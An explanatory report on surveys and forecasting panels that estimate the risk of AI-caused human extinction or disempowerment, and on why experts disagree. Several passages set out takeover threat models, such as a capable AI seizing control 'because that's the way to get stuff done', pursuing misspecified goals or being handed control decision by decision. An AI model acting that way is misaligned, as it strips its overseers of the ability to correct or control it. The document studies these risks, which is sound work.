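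AI Impacts gives several reasons to trust the researchers' percentages. For instance, someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would presumably round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. This assumes that people already have a number in mind, but the graduates' answers suggest that many make one up from whatever cues they are given. AI Impacts also argues that answers such as 10% or 50%, which many researchers gave, are hard to explain as failed attempts to express a tiny number. Yet half of the graduates' percentage answers were also 5% or higher, and their median was still far lower in the other format. Another argument is that researchers who have thought more about the subject, and have probably encountered other small probabilities, give similar or slightly higher estimates. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some people may think about it a lot because they were already worried.

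AI Impacts argues more convincingly that this was a single experiment and that the lower answer is not necessarily better. A person who has just read about lightning may name an enormous number because the examples make it seem appropriate. AI researchers also have more quantitative training than most graduates. The XPT's superforecasters, who are used to working with small probabilities, gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%. That is far below 5%, but tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 15 million.

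Until someone repeats the experiment with AI researchers, the safest reading of 5% is "unlikely, but not negligible". Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, suspected that many respondents entered 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and would treat the figure as an upper limit on the typical researcher's view. Comparisons between years or between groups are less affected by this problem, because everyone answered in the same format.

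### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In 2023, respondents who estimated when AI could do every task and those who estimated when it could do every occupation gave dates 69 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. They told only the task group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Testing the questions also led the researchers to suspect that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Some respondents may have estimated when employers would adopt the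 machines, though the question asked only when automation would be feasible.

These explanations make the respondents look less confused, but a reader still doesn't know which date to use. Someone can quote 2047 to claim that researchers expect human-level AI within a generation, or 2116 to claim that they think it is most of a century away. The groups differ much less about an early arrival. The group asked about tasks gave a 10% chance that all of them could be automated by 2027, and the group asked about occupations gave the same chance for 2037.

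For a third estimate, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, which gives the earlier date some support because it is close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations.

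A large sample does not solve this problem. Averaging many poor guesses can produce a good one if the errors cancel out, but if the wording of a question pushes most people in the same direction, the average keeps the error.

The uncertainty over dates has little effect on the question about long-run effects, because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. It matters much more for the chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. That limit leaves 76 years for a disaster if AI surpasses people in 2047, but only seven if it does so in 2116. Yet the median was 5% both with and without the time limit. Either most respondents expected any disaster to come well within the 100 years, or few worked through a timeline before they answered.

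### Which catastrophe did they have in mind?

The survey's three direct questions combined extinction with disempowerment because the organisers wanted to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. The survey therefore did not establish the claim in many January 2024 headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts largely concedes this.

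Extinction alone can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment combined, so if respondents were consistent, their median for extinction on the undated question would be at most 5%, and possibly much lower. Grace and colleagues observe that answers about an "extremely bad" effect were close to those about extinction or disempowerment, which may mean that respondents had few other disasters in mind. But this doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was compared with disempowerment.

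Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the organisers asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist. One of the three versions of the question named a cause, human inability to control AI, and it produced the highest median, so vagueness is not an obvious reason for the high numbers. It still makes them harder to interpret. AI Impacts adds that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment". Asking about the two separately would remove much of the doubt and take little extra effort.

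### Who paid, and who wrote the questions?

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds, according to Scientific American. The effective altruism movement tries to use resources to do as much good as possible and has increasingly treated AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Some researchers suspect that the movement influenced the wording of the extinction questions.

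Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to the respondents, and Grace thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce bias. Grace also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

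These replies deal mainly with deliberate distortion. Distortion could also be unintentional, because people who consider extinction important will naturally ask about it, and being asked may make it seem more likely. Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. He is right about the question on long-run effects, and anyone who quotes its results should mention that assumption. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment did not include it, and the average answers to them were higher. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

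Outsiders can check much of the work. The organisers registered their plan of analysis in advance and published the questions and the anonymised answers. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its alarm about AI. The response rate before reminders was 8–9% for every combination, although Grace says this was not a careful experiment. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent check on the results, though two members of its team had worked on the first ESPAI. It found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad effect.

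The funding is a good reason to read the questions closely, but it is not evidence that respondents answered falsely. The difference between 2% and 5% is a better reason to be cautious about the exact number.

### Does a probability hide what researchers worry about?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), the UCL team that asked researchers to describe their greatest worry in their own words, object to ESPAI's whole approach. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" among them.

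The team sorted 3,718 written replies into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each reply. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, less than hype at 5.1%. AI Impacts could not have discovered this variety with its own list of eleven scenarios, so the objection is sound on this point.

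The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although a researcher who fears a permanent loss of control could have fallen under any of them. Together with existential risk, these categories come to about 10% at most, which is still a small minority but three times the figure the team emphasises.

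Probabilities hide disagreement only if a reader sees just the median. ESPAI's full results show how widely respondents differed. They also show that many respondents were individually uncertain, since 64% gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. A researcher who holds both views could not express them by naming a single worry.

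Non-response remains a bigger problem for the UCL survey than for ESPAI, even though the UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, not the 4% that AI Impacts gives. The higher rate includes everyone who started the survey, which was 7,595 of the 99,516 authors the team invited without offering payment. After removing incomplete surveys and those without consent, the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). The team accepts that people who chose to answer are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

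### What survives the objections?

ESPAI gives good evidence that many AI researchers take seriously the possibility of an outcome as bad as extinction. Non-response bias would have to be improbably strong for the concern to be confined to a handful of people with a special interest in the subject. This justifies Grace's more modest claim that the survey disproves the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Trends are also fairly reliable where the questions stayed the same, such as the shift to earlier predicted dates for human-level AI between 2022 and 2023.

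The survey does not reliably measure the danger itself. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Christiano defends the survey but thinks that typical researchers have not considered AI's impacts very seriously and are reporting an intuitive reaction. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents may be sincere, but there is little reason to think they can distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk. The results also can't support a claim about extinction alone or a firm date for human-level AI. A more accurate headline in January 2024 would have been that more than half of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction.

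## What do forecasting panels estimate, and how accurate have forecasts about AI been?

ESPAI respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey. Participants in the XPT forecasting tournament typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether the benefits of research outweigh its dangers. With that much time, panel members can look up evidence, write out their reasons, read each other's and revise their numbers. The organisers can also reward good forecasts and question the same people again months later to see who has changed their mind.

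Panel organisers also try to define each outcome precisely enough that nobody can dispute afterwards whether it happened. In mid-2026, for example, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models. Strict definitions can exclude very similar events in this way, but looser ones would let almost any forecaster claim to have been right.

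These methods don't guarantee good forecasts. Panels are much smaller than ESPAI's sample, and people who volunteer for months of forecasting may differ from their colleagues even more than people who answer a single survey do.

### Four months of debate

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including about 30 who specialised in AI. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated and revised again. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

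The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded. For the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will answer. This gives people a reason to take a question about 2100 seriously, though it directly measures only how well they know their peers. Hadshar reports that participants who did well on it tended to be less worried. Among the AI experts who scored in the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the AI experts, but that top group had only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they predicted one another's answers more accurately, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

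| Median XPT forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 was about 200 times as high. The superforecasters still thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction this century, although they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (a 4% chance). When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

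Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the debate barely narrowed the gap between the two sides, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where their forecasts wouldn't soon be tested. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The pattern of forecasts could also arise without this bias, because someone who fears AI systems that don't exist yet would naturally see little danger in the next few years. It is harder to explain this way why they misjudged other people's views.

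Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained in an account quoted in *The Extinction Tournament* that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. He also recalled meeting no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not find a way to make them look more closely. The organisers reported that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most had not changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller study, from the same spring, of the reasons for the disagreement.

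### What LEAP's members expect

The institute plans to continue LEAP until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first full report, lists 339 experts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public answer many of the same questions. Because the panel is fixed, a change in the average can't simply come from different people replying, as it can between two waves of ESPAI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated questioning may also show which experts respond best to new evidence.

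LEAP's forecasts of AI killing more than 10% of humanity come from its ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The estimate for 2050 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the estimate for 2030 was about twelve times as high. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

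The institute also asked about catastrophes of that size from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the total risk by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of it to AI. AI's share fell to roughly 30% when slow progress was assumed. Some members gave AI a large share because they thought it would soon play a part in almost any disaster. Others regarded dangers such as nuclear war as largely separate from AI.

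Superforecasters gave a median chance of 70% that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters most often mentioned AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes, followed by military systems. In the XPT, however, superforecasters had given much lower figures than AI experts for mass death. The two panels had different members, but the results suggest that superforecasters can expect AI to do serious harm and still doubt that it would approach the scale of extinction.

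LEAP's 10% and ESPAI's median of 5% describe different outcomes, so they don't show that experts have become twice as worried since 2023. A permanent AI takeover that killed nobody would count under ESPAI's question but not LEAP's. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed 15% of humanity, and civilisation then recovered, that might count under LEAP's question but would not under ESPAI's. LEAP's figure is also conditional on rapid progress by 2030 and covers only the period up to 2100, while ESPAI's best-known question had no such condition or end date. In addition, many of LEAP's experts are not AI researchers.

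The XPT is a better comparison because it used the same death toll and final year. Its AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% in 2022, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. LEAP's broader group put it at 10% in 2026, even assuming rapid progress. Neither comparison shows that experts became more worried, though LEAP's AI specialists might have given a higher figure than its other members.

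In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports members' ratings of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

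A high score on this scale may mean a good or a bad outcome. When the institute asked separately about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. As in ESPAI, someone can expect a positive effect and still see a substantial chance of disaster.

### Slow, moderate or rapid?

The forecasts for mass death depend on what "slow" and "rapid" mean, and critics had already objected to how LEAP's first round used these words. The institute described three possible worlds in 2030. In the slow one, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Critics thought even this was fast, and that anyone who expected less had no suitable option. One of the report's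 authors replied that panel members only had to choose the best match, so the slow option also covered slower worlds, and added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The critics had a stronger case about how the institute reported the answers. It had asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, and the institute at first presented these as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a candidate who can expect 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert could be almost certain that moderate progress will be the best description and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. The institute agreed and corrected its report.

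The mistake matters for anyone who wants one overall figure from the ninth round, which requires multiplying the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adding the results. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, but the 28% and 23% can't serve as the probabilities. Readers have to supply their own, along with a risk for moderate progress. A reader who is sure that progress will be rapid can use the 10% directly, or the 2% if they are sure it will be slow.

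### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Some of the XPT's questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of them, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. One burst of progress in language models could explain all four underestimates, so they are not independent mistakes.

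The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Those formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to prefer a panel's median to one member's opinion.

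A group that expected rapid progress did better over a shorter period. The research group Epoch AI checked predictions for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people. AI Digest ran the survey, and most respondents had heard about it through its newsletter or social media posts. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

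| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

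The forecasters were close on mathematics and fairly close on software, but they underestimated AI's skill at cybersecurity. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They were worse at predicting how much customers would spend and how much the public would worry. Those errors are relevant to existential risk because forecasting a catastrophe requires predicting how people and institutions will react, as well as what AI can do.

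LEAP's members may be underestimating progress too. In the panel's eighth round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the round closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

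### A Millennium Prize problem by 2050

In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2050. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

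On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported the result that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

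The match with the question is close but imperfect. ESPAI counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to try, so a result from a company like Anthropic is the right kind of evidence. But the question was about what AI can do, and Alpöge guided the approach until, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The question also covered more than one such problem, and one proof does not mean that AI can solve the others. Finally, an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so the forecast was not strictly wrong. It was still a poor guide to the next three years, because a reader who planned by it would have expected success 24 years later than it came.

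LEAP's wording fits the event better. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, and a quarter gave 30% or less. The event happened little more than a year into the fifteen-year period. That timing is more informative about the forecast's accuracy than the event itself, which is consistent with a 60% probability.

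The proof also affects how to read LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe. The first round's slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant but rarely produces feasible new solutions to difficult problems, no longer describes mathematics. AI could still prove much less capable at physical work or at running a business, but the 2% attached to slow progress now seems less relevant than it did in June 2026.

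### Why being right about progress is not enough

Researchers and superforecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, and the people most worried about AI have on the whole expected faster progress, but this does not show that the worried are probably right about extinction. In the XPT, the same people made short-term forecasts and estimated long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between their accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI likewise found little difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

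Extinction also requires more than capable machines. In Growiec and Prettner's chain of probabilities, progress on benchmarks mainly affects the first, that transformative AI arrives. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI would take over important decisions, or whether its goals would conflict with ours. Hadshar reports that when the XPT's organisers later asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Correcting a mistake about progress would therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate several times over, but it would still be far below the experts'.

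Waiting until 2100 would not settle the disagreement either. Humanity has a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI until then if the superforecasters are right, and a 97% chance if the experts are. Survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate, so it would tell people almost nothing about which group had judged the risk better. Extinction is about eight times as likely under the experts' estimate, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

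We can learn more from intermediate events. The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Serious accidents and failures of control would be more relevant still, because they are evidence about the later steps in the argument for existential risk.

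### 241 language models, one answer

AI systems have started to compete with human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in mid-2026 that they would match the best human forecasters within about six months on short-run questions, such as who will win an election. It is natural to ask them about existential risk too.

On 6 November 2026, Kauk put ESPAI's question about human extinction or disempowerment with no time limit, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. When Kauk asked the models to choose the most likely cause from four options, they chose loss of control over AI 88% of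 the time.

Kauk thinks the 241 language models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, because the models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys, and developers train them to answer sensitive questions in particular ways. The models referred to polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 241 human experts who had worked separately. If most of the models learned from the same articles about p(doom), adding another hundred models provides little new information about the danger.

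Some of the results are harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. The cheapest models gave about 7% and the most expensive about 13%, and expensive models tend to be more capable. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same estimate but a higher worst case. More capable models may assess the risk better, or they may have been trained on more of the literature about it. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, but their estimates were no higher. More similar training could explain the closer agreement. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay similar when developers leave published ones out of the training data.

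The study used a single English prompt that asked for a number between 0 and 1, so it can't show whether the models would still answer about 10% in another format. The graduates' answers changed greatly when they were asked for "1 in X" instead. Still, people who ask a chatbot about existential risk will probably get a figure near 10% from whichever model they use, and may mistake this for a consensus that human experts have never reached.

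## What range of views do experts hold, and why do they disagree?

Human experts have never agreed on a figure for the risk as closely as the language models do. Some of the best-known experts differ over a single step in the argument, such as whether engineers could correct a dangerous system in time. Others reject the whole argument, or think it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Their reasons deserve more attention than their numbers, because readers can check a reason against what has happened since.

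### Nearly certain, if anyone builds it with today's methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Their prediction is conditional and has no date. Someone who fully accepted it, but thought governments had an even chance of permanently preventing superintelligence, would give a p(doom) of about 50%.

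Growiec and Prettner lay out the reasoning behind such views. A system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, a principle known as orthogonality, so greater intelligence will not by itself make AI kind. Developers would also struggle to specify a good goal. People don't know exactly what they value, and a system that maximizes a rough substitute, such as GDP per person, may destroy what they cared about. Even a well-chosen goal could be altered in training or change as the system learned more. Growiec and Prettner add, following Yudkowsky and Soares, that the solution has to work on "the first critical try", because nobody could correct a system that had already taken control.

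Many safety researchers accept most of these steps but aren't nearly certain of the conclusion. Paul Christiano objected in 2022 that even with only one try at the critical moment, researchers can learn beforehand from experiments and failures with weaker systems. How much they can learn depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system able to take over will differ from all earlier ones in exactly the way that matters.

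When Soares presented the case at Harvard in March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin asked whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI, since learning from human writing may make them better at interpreting human goals (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The usual reply is that a system can understand people's goals without having the same goals itself.

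### A substantial chance

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% risk over the coming decades was "not grounded on science". In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is easiest to accept if there is a safer way to get the same benefits. Hinton himself expects AI to bring great medical benefits, which people could lose by forgoing it.

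Hinton had conceded part of Huang's point a few weeks earlier. He told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable enough guess but that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report of the interview. He also called it silly to say 1%, which seems inconsistent with saying that nobody can estimate the risk, unless he meant that ignorance is a reason to avoid very low numbers. His percentage also doesn't show how much his expected timeline has shortened. He used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years away or less.

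Hinton argues that an AI could endanger people without being stupid or malicious. He imagines asking one to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. But he says present systems care mainly about achieving the goal they have been given, and a much smarter one would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He thinks more intelligence might make people safer if the system's main concern were human well-being.

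Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, told Australia's ABC in 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. He explained his reasoning more fully in a 2025 paper with colleagues, which traced the danger mainly to agents, AI systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. The paper proposed building AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. On this view, the risk depends heavily on which kind of AI companies choose to build. Bengio and Hinton also contributed to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

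Christiano is among the experts who most carefully separate their estimates for different outcomes. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. A journalist could therefore have reported his p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%. In September 2026 he warned that people would permanently lose control if alignment methods did not become more robust. Because this warning was conditional, it does not show that his overall estimate has risen.

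### Very unlikely, or a confused picture

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Hinton and Bengio, so a lack of technical knowledge can hardly explain why he reached the opposite conclusion from theirs. In a debate in Toronto in June 2023, he argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would give AI suitable objectives and gradually make it safer, as they had with aircraft. He has also long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because text teaches them too little about the physical world.

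People who fear an AI takeover can accept that intelligence does not itself create a desire to dominate. In Hinton's example, the system takes control because control is useful for almost any task. The dispute is then about whether engineers can set objectives reliably and whether they will catch mistakes while they are still small. AI's recent achievements in mathematics weaken the argument that language models are a dead end for abstract reasoning, but they are not evidence of how well such models can run a factory or a power grid.

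Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took LeCun's side in Toronto. (Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to ESPAI, is a different researcher.) In a 2019 newspaper essay, Melanie Mitchell called it a mistake to imagine a machine that could outwit humanity but lacked the common sense to understand what people meant by their instructions. This is a good objection to the story of a machine that destroys the world by following a trivial order too literally. It has less force against Hinton, who also expects a very intelligent system to understand what people meant, but doubts that it would care.

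### The wrong question

Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the attention existential risk receives. In March 2023 she and three co-authors argued that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development focused on imagined dangers and neglected existing ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which they can test, instead of a supposedly all-knowing machine.

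A person could accept all of Gebru's argument about priorities and still think the risk of extinction is 10%. Her advice to build limited systems resembles Bengio's, though for very different reasons. They disagree more over whether talk of extinction helps to restrain AI companies or makes their products seem more powerful than they are.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will change the world suddenly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organisations needed time to adopt them. They expect people to keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, and they distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it. In 2024, they had argued that estimates of existential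 risk are too unreliable to guide policy because forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory to work from. Hinton agrees that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, but he draws the opposite conclusion.

Growiec and Prettner place many economists in a similar middle position, doubtful of both extinction and explosive economic growth. They also give an economic reason for concern that doesn't depend on AI rebelling. Companies that keep slow human decision-makers may lose to companies that don't, so people could hand over control one decision at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect businesses to hold back when a system proves unreliable. That restraint is more plausible where mistakes show up quickly than where they build up unnoticed.

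Slow adoption would also offer less protection if the important changes happened inside the companies that build AI. They can use their newest models for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Much of the recent disagreement is therefore about AI that speeds up AI research.

### 25% among people who work on the problem

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

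The summit's median is five times ESPAI's figure of 5% for a similar outcome within 100 years, but the summit's question didn't specify a cause, whereas ESPAI asked about "future AI advances". One respondent attributed most of their figure to indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

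Safety specialists could give much higher risk estimates than other researchers even if nobody learned anything from working on safety. Suppose 600 of 1,000 young researchers put the risk at 5%, 300 put it at 10% and 100 put it at 25%. The more worried they are, the more likely they are to choose a career in safety.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who enter AI safety | Number who enter |
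|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 25% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The median among all 1,000 is 5%. Among the 51 who enter the field it is 25%, although none of them has changed their mind. The numbers are invented, but they show that selection alone could produce a gap as large as the real one. Selection may also continue after people enter the field. Someone who studies the problem and decides it is minor will probably find another job, and those who stay are more likely to be invited to an event about existential security and to want to attend. Critics of the summit survey complained that the organisers had drawn mostly on one intellectual circle within AI safety.

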